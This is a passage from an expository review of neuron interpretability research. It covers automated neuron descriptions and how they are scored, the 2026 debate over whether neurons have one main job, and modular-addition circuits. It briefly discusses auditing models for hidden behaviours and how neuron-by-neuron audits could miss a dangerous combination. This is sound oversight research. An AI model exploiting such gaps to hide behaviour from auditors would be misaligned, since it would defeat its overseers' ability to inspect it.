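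Vague wording makes this worse. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. They would prefer a formal language, such as a programming language, for explanations people intend to rely on.

Their second experiment was an intervention test. They chose tasks that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly and that depend on a concept, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They then patched the activations of neurons described as representing that concept from one prompt into another, and counted how often the answer changed to match the first prompt, for example to the other country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's descriptions, at random, and by how closely activation followed the relevant words in the test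 inputs. They patched increasing shares of neurons from the top of each ranking.

Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by measured activation did far better than both. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked this way accounted for 80% of the effect. The descriptions were therefore a poor guide to which neurons mattered, even though such neurons could be found. No single neuron changed the answer on any task. This is weaker evidence against the descriptions, because a concept spread over hundreds of neurons would give the same result even if every description were accurate.

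OpenAI had acknowledged in its summary that the method describes a correlation, does not explain what mechanism produces a neuron's behaviour or how the neuron affects later layers, and may fail on unusual text.

### Similar scores in an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good score shows that the description has captured something the network learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions.

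To save money, they used *fuzzing* instead of simulation. A judge model reads the description and a text with certain tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. EleutherAI, the research group that built the software, estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features this way would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

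Features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones in the larger models, but worse in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model a new random vector at each position, so a repeated word got a different vector each time. Scores then dropped to near chance.

Descriptions of features in a random network may be accurate because a given word still enters the network as the same vector every time, and random weights scramble that vector without erasing it. A sparse autoencoder can then find a direction that is active on "door" and little else, which "the word door" correctly describes. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In random networks, most features' activation was concentrated on one or a few words at every depth, while in the trained model it spread over more words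 in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features.

So the judge was scoring correctly. The score measures whether a phrase can predict when a feature is active, and a feature can be easy to predict even if it reflects nothing the network learned. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They also scored autoencoder features by fuzzing, so their result applies only by analogy to neurons and to scoring by simulation. Fuzzing is itself flawed, since Chen found that the placement of the marks reveals the answer in several public datasets. This flaw probably doesn't explain Heap and colleagues' result, because it would have raised the control's score too.

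### Better writers and more than one description

Written descriptions of neurons have improved since 2023. MaxAct++, a pipeline from 2024, generates many candidate descriptions of a neuron and keeps the one that best lets a simulator predict the neuron's activity. Its descriptions score higher than human ones on automated measures. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the description of a polysemantic neuron into several and revises them after checking the neuron's activations. This raised correlation scores in three open models, though researchers began to dispute that year how many neurons need several descriptions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to describe its own features describes them better than other models do, including more capable ones. Other researchers have moved from describing single neurons to describing a model's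 whole internal state.

A description can predict when a neuron activates without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely in the next word or add one to a count of sentences. *ADAG* (2026) therefore uses two descriptions, one for the inputs that activate a group of neurons and one for the outputs that the group promotes or suppresses. A separate simulator tests the second description by using it to predict, on a scale from −10 to 10, how much the group promotes or suppresses each possible continuation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) adds a causal check, which forces a feature to a high value and tests whether the description fits the resulting text better than text produced by forcing some other feature.

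### Neurons with two inputs

Newer language models also have a more complicated kind of neuron than GPT-2 XL. A *gated* neuron reads the residual stream x with two weight vectors instead of one, and adds to the stream

Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function that stays close to z for large positive numbers and dips slightly below zero for negative ones. The gate value and the input value can each be positive or negative, so there are four sign combinations, and two of them push the stream along w_out while the other two push it the opposite way.

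*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that collects examples separately for each combination of gate and input signs. One example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, whose output vector points towards the word "again". Its two input vectors are similar to each other and point away from "again". The gate is positive and the input negative in 67.7% of cases, although similar vectors would be expected to give values of the same sign most of the time. In these cases the neuron pushes against "again", and the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both values are negative in 17.34% of cases, which makes their product positive, so the neuron promotes "again". The strongest examples come from places where "again" is a likely next word, such as after "once". The other two combinations had no obvious pattern.

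A search for the largest activations would miss the clearest of these patterns, because a negative gate keeps the product small. With an input value of −4, a gate value of 3 gives about −11.4, while a gate value of −1 gives only about +1.1. Two people interpreted examples from a single neuron, so this doesn't establish how common such behaviour is. But it shows that a description written from top excerpts can omit a whole mode of a gated neuron's behaviour, and that adding more top excerpts won't reveal it.

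### Starting from the weights

The alternative is to start from the neuron's weights, which don't depend on any choice of text. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this with a method called ROTATE. Multiplying a weight vector w by U, the table that the model uses to turn its final vector into word scores, gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. For neurons with a single clear concept, a few tokens have extreme numbers and the rest sit near the average, a shape that statisticians measure with *kurtosis*. ROTATE looks for a vector v close to w whose kurtosis is high, by minimising

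loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term favours a sharp list of tokens, the second keeps v pointing in nearly the same direction as w, and λ sets the balance between them. The method then masks the tokens that dominated v and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results *channels*.

A language model then describes each channel from its top tokens and from text examples that activate it, so the descriptions, unlike the channels, don't come from the weights alone. To test a description, Avrahamy and colleagues had a model write 40 examples that fit it and 40 that didn't, then checked whether the neuron was significantly more active on the first set. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% for descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features and about 20% for random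 ones.

They also removed single channels from a neuron's weights. The neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on inputs aligned with the removed channel but barely changed on inputs aligned with other channels. Some of that drop follows arithmetically from having sorted the inputs by how well they aligned with each channel. The small change on the other inputs is more informative, because removing a channel would have affected those inputs too if the channels overlapped heavily.

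Finally, they merged the channel descriptions into full descriptions of 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A judge model read an excerpt that activated the neuron and chose between ROTATE's description and a rival method's. On excerpts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons with MaxAct++. On the top 100, it roughly tied with a method that combines the strongest excerpts with the tokens read from the weights. One would hope for this pattern from a method that doesn't start from the strongest activations. But every excerpt activated the neuron, so a description that covers more topics has an advantage and isn't penalized for predicting activity that doesn't occur. Simulation scoring showed the same weakness on the "2000 and 2001" neuron.

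### What a high score licenses

On the fit test, a simulation score of 0.8 supports only the claim that the description gives a good idea of where the neuron is strongly active on text like the scoring excerpts. The score is a correlation, and its square, 64%, is the share of the variation in activity that the simulation captures. Showing that the neuron is active on all the inputs described and no others requires a test like Huang and colleagues', with examples chosen to catch a description that is too broad.

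A simulation score provides no evidence about the intervention test, because computing it doesn't involve changing anything inside the network. An ablation score provides some, since it shows whether the simulated activations can replace the real ones on ordinary text. But it doesn't show that the neuron represents the concept named in the description. To show that, researchers have to swap or force the activation and find the change in output that the description predicts.

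The descriptions are furthest from passing the composition test. Huang and colleagues point out that two neurons can share the description "numbers" even though one detects a number and the other compares two numbers. A complete list of descriptions therefore would not show how the neurons work together. The simulations could not reproduce the network's behaviour either. The average score in layer 10 is 0.147, and a simulation with that score captures about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activity. A layer rebuilt from such simulations would pass almost none of the original signal to the next layer.

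## The 2026 claim that most neurons have one main job

Nick Cammarata started the project that produced those low scores. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the scores had misled the field. The essay claims that most neurons in current language models have one main job, and that researchers had blamed the networks for the limits of their own tools. If this is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle them.

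Cammarata contrasts two reasons why one neuron might respond to several things. Under generalisation, a network groups things that are alike in some way relevant to its task. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons also groups things that have nothing in common. The difference determines whether short descriptions of neurons can work. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to pointed shapes can guess how it will respond to a shape nobody has tested. If a neuron responds to unrelated things such as cats and cars, the only accurate description is a list, and nobody can use that list to predict what else the neuron responds to.

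### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote in 2020, presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron, numbered 4e:55, also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that spotting the pattern took about five seconds, after thousands of hours on the model.

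Any two pictures have something in common, so a good explanation of this neuron has to account for more than cats and cars. The V-shape explanation also accounts for pool tables, which "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect. A neuron for animal faces should respond to a Dobermann, but Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that this neuron responds to neither a Dobermann's face nor a snail's shell. A stricter test would follow the work on curve detectors by using plain V shapes at different angles, with no cat or car around them. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. A later neuron that distinguishes cats from cars therefore needs information from elsewhere.

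*Zoom In* also used a circuit to introduce superposition. In it, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This is a better argument against superposition than the V shape, because storage is useless if nothing reads it. But it removes only one example, and some of the curve detectors in the same network are spread over several neurons.

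The original InceptionV1 had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though the smaller ones had coarser neurons. For example, a smaller network had one car neuron, while a larger one had neurons for many specific cars. Under superposition, a network short of neurons should mix unrelated things more. The small networks are therefore the most informative evidence here, provided that "easily interpretable" meant the same thing at every size.

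### How one job grows into several

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron adds responses related to ones it already has, and later additions can build on earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person looking only at the finished neuron would see two triggers that seem unrelated. The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper Cammarata worked on, before it was easy to watch neurons develop.

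Sometimes the link is there in the finished neuron but hard to see. *I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes the case of a neuron in a frontier language model that was active mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata expected that this one would finally be an arbitrary mixture. But the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". In Cammarata's view, calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that nobody has a good explanation yet. The fault may lie with the tools, a badly trained network, or an observer who thinks only in groups of nouns.

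This makes the hypothesis hard to refute by looking at trained neurons. "Iy" is close to "diy" and "diy" is close to "do it yourself", and with enough intermediate links, a patient reader could connect almost any two triggers. Training history gives a better test. If recursive generalization is right, each new response should be adjacent to one the neuron already has, whereas under superposition it could appear anywhere. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original design, which still produces messy late layers, and tracked the least legible neurons. Their new responses were adjacent to existing ones, as recursive generalization predicts. The strength of this evidence depends on whether "adjacent" was defined before anyone looked at the results.

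### What the audits counted

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called *poles*. This is reasonable, since the two push the residual stream in opposite directions, but it also makes it easier to find that most units have one job. A neuron that is active on tax law at one pole and on football at the other can be counted as one polysemantic neuron or as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and those two jobs can still be different.

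| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons, by automated scoring of written descriptions | About 1.7% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons, judged with current AI tools | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | About 90% with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, 2% to 4% not yet understood |

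The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out, because the 2023 figure came from automated scores and the 2026 figures depend on somebody's judgement of what counts as one job. The two GPT-2 XL audits are the most useful comparison. They cover the same network, so the whole difference between 1.7% and 70% comes from better tools and different criteria. The margin of error for a sample of 500 is about four percentage points, which is small next to the uncertainty about the criteria. Qwen3-32B may really have cleaner neurons than GPT-2 XL, but the last rise in the table also includes the effect of changing from neurons to poles.

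The result also depends on whether an auditor includes weaker activations. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the Titanic, and more weakly on text about other sea voyages and the steam engines of the period. An auditor who examines only the strong activations will find a narrower job. Cammarata acknowledges this, adds that the share also varies with depth in the network, and asks readers to treat the percentages as a rough guide. An audit can also overcount a neuron's jobs. One auditing tool listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but many of these turned out to be places where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the text before each activation.

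### How many neurons a behaviour needs

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from particular behaviours and looked for the neurons that cause them. They found that a circuit made of MLP neurons needs about as few units as one made of sparse autoencoder features.

Two choices of method matter here. They measured the neurons' activations and not the layer's output, in which W_out has already mixed thousands of neurons together. A single number in that output belongs to no neuron in particular, so a circuit built from such numbers can look much larger than it is. They also used attribution to find the important neurons without switching each one off in turn. In its basic form, attribution estimates the contribution of neuron i as

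contribution of i ≈ aᵢ · ∂m/∂aᵢ

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". The derivative says how much m would change if aᵢ changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives it for every neuron at once. Since this estimate can be poor where the network is strongly nonlinear, Arora and colleagues used a refined version, RelP, which changes how the calculation passes back through those steps.

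On a standard benchmark of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. On a task that requires finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small sets of neurons corresponded to separate steps, such as finding the state, and steering them changed the answer. This is causal evidence, which an audit of top-activating excerpts can't provide. But it is evidence about how many neurons control a behaviour. A hundred neurons could do so even if no one could say what any of them did, and subject-verb agreement is a narrow task.

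### What neurons add to the output

Most descriptions of neurons cover what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work for Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output towards "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The text that activates the neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and the Bible, and an automatic description of that text doesn't mention John, even though the neuron has the same simple effect on the output in both cases.

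Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some regularity is built in, because a neuron can only add multiples of one vector. But that vector could have pointed towards two unrelated concepts together, and the low figure suggests that it rarely does. A neuron could still pass this test and have two jobs if it adds one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole, because it never contributes both at once.

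The 2026 paper also reports that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the network. This makes it easier to combine explanations of individual neurons, since a reader can compare neurons from different layers without translating between them. The results on facts are more mixed. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So each neuron may be easy to interpret even when no small group of them holds the fact.

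Readable neurons can be useful well before anyone understands the whole network. The companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons to detect harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These applications need some neurons to have reliable labels, but they don't need the labels to explain the network as a whole.

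### Goodfire's own measurements

OpenAI employees were among the essay's most excited readers. One, who posts as Roon, thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball wrote Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* about what would follow if Cammarata was right, but warned that the finding or its interpretation could be wrong. Interpretability researchers were more reserved. Chris Potts, a co-author of Huang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4's descriptions, raised the need for rigorous evaluation. The essay was informal and its audits were preliminary, so it could not meet that need.

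On 10 November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. To test how much of the neurons' activity the model needs, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, by 2.9%.

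That result matters because people can describe only the strong activations. If the model relied mostly on weak activations, good descriptions of the strong ones would miss most of the computation. But an average loss can hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues report separately on restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where a neuron's gate and input values are both negative. These activations are usually small, so a cut-off based on strength tends to remove them.

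The sparsity also varies between models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, keeping the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%. The Goodfire result amounts to keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and leaving one always-on expert untouched. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models don't use experts, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A small share supports calling neurons sparse, but anyone trying to follow a computation still has to deal with the number of neurons kept.

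Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted these small circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Modes define a neuron's job better than similarity between excerpts does, because they depend more on what the network does with the neuron and less on whether a reader can think of a word that covers all the excerpts. There were exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

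Finally, research agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, which other models then used in three ways:

- A judge predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- A simulator predicted strong activations token by token. Putting its predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most damage that could be undone in that setting.
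- A writer produced text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is the most convincing because it applies the description beyond the text that produced it. The first is weaker than it looks because random text rarely exposes a description that is too broad. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time, both on passages that activate a neuron and on passages that don't. In a realistic search, the neuron might be active in only one passage out of 100. The judge would then wrongly pick about five of the other 99, so only about 16% of the passages picked would activate the neuron. The 73% result is closer to an intervention test, but it covers only strong activations and one neuron at a time.

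### Loose criteria and missing connections

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata replies that the exact percentage matters little because the important question is why things share a neuron. Judging by strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small.

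"Iy" and "do it yourself" may share a neuron for a good reason, but a person who has only the label "do it yourself" will still fail to predict how the neuron responds to "iy". Knowing how the mixture arose is not enough to predict the neuron's behaviour, which requires a description of everything in the mixture, including the offshoots.

Even if each neuron had one job, that would not rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity and gives examples of polysemantic neurons without superposition. Superposition without polysemantic neurons is also possible. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write into a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per position, where at most 1,600 directions can be perpendicular to one another. The neurons' outputs would therefore overlap in the stream even if every neuron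 had exactly one job, and later components would have to handle the overlap.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who holds explanations to a much stricter standard than a readable label, objected that understanding a network also requires explaining how its neurons are connected. Head Topics attributes the same point to Nanda. Cammarata's essay partly addresses this objection by recommending that researchers study circuits and watch data flow through them, but the evidence in the audits is about single neurons.

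### Two named neurons and a staircase light

Many staircases have a light with one switch at the top and one at the bottom. Suppose a small network controls such a light. Its inputs l and r are 1 when a switch is up and 0 when it is down, and it has two neurons:

A = σ(l + r)

B = σ(l + r − 1)

where σ turns negative numbers into zero. An auditor would label A "a switch is up" and B "both switches are up". Both labels are correct, and together with the activation values they leave nothing about either neuron unexplained. The light comes on when the network's output is above zero. The last two columns give the output for two possible sets of output weights.

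| Switches up | A | B | Output A − B | Output A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the output A − B, the light is on whenever at least one switch is up. With A − 2B, it is on only when the switches are in different positions. A staircase light should work this second way, because flipping either switch then always changes it. Neither neuron's label mentions a difference between the switches. The two networks have the same neurons with the same labels, so you couldn't determine which light is installed by auditing the neurons.

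Adding the two output weights to the labels explains this network completely. That supports Cammarata's recommendation to study circuits, and it also shows that someone who has a label for every neuron still needs the connections to understand the network. With only two neurons, the connections can be understood at a glance. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the 320 strongest expert neurons in a layer for a single token form 51,040 pairs and about 5.4 million groups of three. Most of those combinations surely do nothing special, but nobody can identify the exceptions from the labels.

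Nanda worries about these combinations. Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but the logic is the same as for the staircase, because an auditor who searched the labels for dangerous words would find nothing.

Cammarata could reasonably reply that if a combination matters, some later neuron probably responds to it and will get its own label. If A − 2B had fed into another neuron, an auditor would have labelled that neuron "the switches differ", and the map would have shown the computation. This reply is weaker near the end of a network, where sums of neurons go straight into the scores for the next word and no later neuron represents the result. It also leaves out attention heads, which aren't neurons. And a later neuron might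 respond to the combination only weakly, or only on prompts that no auditor has tried.

### Does understanding compound?

Cammarata expects the connections to become easier to understand as the labels accumulate, much as each piece placed in a jigsaw narrows down what can go next to it. A neuron's weights link it to earlier and later neurons, so a proposed label has to fit the neighbours' labels as well as the neuron's own excerpts. In a small example, researchers could check how the curve detectors worked because they knew which earlier neurons detected lines. Cammarata also expects larger models to help, because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise.

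From this Cammarata concludes that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. Someone who looks for "deception" directly starts with a fuzzy concept and a pool of unlabelled neurons. With a complete map, they could see which smaller pieces make up deceptive behaviour, and these may not match the everyday word. In the passages thezvi quotes, Cammarata says the last step of the argument, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, is highly speculative. Cammarata also treats the role of combinations as an open question.

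Suppose, based on the audit figures, that 3% of all poles are not yet understood, and take a behaviour that depends on 100 poles, about the size of Arora and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement. If the circuit were a random draw, it would contain three such poles on average, with about a 5% chance of containing none. Having labels for the other 97 would make those three much easier to understand, so they might not stay unexplained for long. But this compounding can also spread a mistake from one label to its neighbours, as in the curve circuits.

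The labels also come mostly from text that auditors already have. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) recalls that an early aim of the field was to find problems before anyone met them in use, including in new situations. For that purpose, the labels must stay accurate on prompts unlike those used to produce them, and so must any account of how neurons combine. A neuron for socks and a neuron for pointed objects might never be strongly active together in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

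## Modular addition, where the formula was known before the layer was understood

Nobody has a formula for what a language model should write next, so it is hard to check an account of how its neurons combine. Some researchers instead study very small networks trained on problems with an exact mathematical answer. The best-studied of these problems is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to P − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by P. With P = 12, for example, 10 + 3 gives 1, just as a three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one.

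Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on modular addition with P = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. It started to answer nearly all of the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*, and Nanda and colleagues examined the network's internals to find out what caused it.

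### Adding angles on a circle

They found that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds angles. Let w = 2πk/P, where the whole number k is called the frequency. The embedding, the table that turns each input token into a vector, represents a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b likewise. The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine the two points:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

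sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder, because P steps of size w make a whole number of turns.

With P = 7 and k = 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 at (0.62, −0.78). Adding 3 and 6 with the first two identities gives (−0.22, 0.97). This is the position of 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

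| Candidate answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but its neighbours on the circle come close. A second frequency helps because it puts the numbers in a different order round the circle, so an answer that nearly wins at one frequency does badly at the other. With P = 113 and k = 1, the neighbours would score 0.998, and the slightest noise could tip the result. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores with a weight α for each:

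score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ · cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

### How much the formula accounted for

This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with the formula's values, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value, so the remaining 5% was mostly noise that made the network slightly worse. The lower loss alone doesn't show how the network adds, because the formula peaks at the correct answer by construction and would give the same loss if it replaced the scores of a network that added in a completely different way.

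The ablations are better evidence that this network depends on these five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the scores sharply raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The output weights read almost entirely from ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and deleting them made the network worse than random guessing.

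The explanation also helped researchers understand grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the network built the circular method gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

Researchers first recognised the addition networks' method because only a few frequencies mattered. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all the frequencies, so they looked uninterpretable, and researchers suspected a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the networks in coordinates suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so 2 · 4 becomes 3² · 3⁴ = 3⁶ = 1, and multiplying means adding exponents. When the numbers are arranged by exponent,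 the multiplication networks also use only a few frequencies.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks can also learn methods other than the circular one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with P = 59. One had ordinary attention and used the circular method, which they named the *Clock*. The other had its attention fixed to always weight the two numbers equally. It also got every sum right, using a different method that they named the *Pizza*.

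The Clock has to multiply a quantity from a by a quantity from b, and ordinary attention makes this possible. The Pizza only needs the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. An absolute value is enough for this, and neurons that cut off negative numbers produce absolute values easily. But the scores now carry an extra factor:

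score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

With P = 7, the sums 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 both give 2, and the Clock scores them identically. In the Pizza, the factor is 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other, which puts their midpoint close to the centre. The right answer's lead over its nearest rival therefore shrinks from 0.38 for 1 + 1 to 0.08 for 3 + 6.

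Both networks answered perfectly, so Zhong and colleagues had to compare how their scores varied. In the Pizza, a small change to a's point has the same effect on a score as the same change to b's point, because the score depends only on the average of the two points. In the Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b. They called the average similarity between the effects of changing a and changing b *gradient symmetricity*. They also measured *distance irrelevance*, which is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends only on a − b and near 1 if a − b makes no difference to it.

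| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Next they cut the fixed-attention network's embedding down to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the failures were among pairs nearly opposite each other on that circle, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the remaining scores. The Clock formula explained about 75% even though it describes the wrong algorithm for this network, so a fit score that high doesn't establish that a formula describes the right one.

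Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed the two designs. As they increased the share of ordinary attention, the trained networks switched rather abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. However, only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles by their strict criterion, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left the other arrangements, which included lines and three-dimensional loops, largely unexplained.

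Researchers disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped all the neurons that share a representation and studied each group as one shape. Across hundreds of circuits, they found equivalent shapes with both kinds of attention and concluded that the networks implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also places both under one scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. The two sides partly describe the networks at different levels of detail. Zhong and colleagues' measurements remain valid, and predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the extra factor.

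### How clipped sums double an angle

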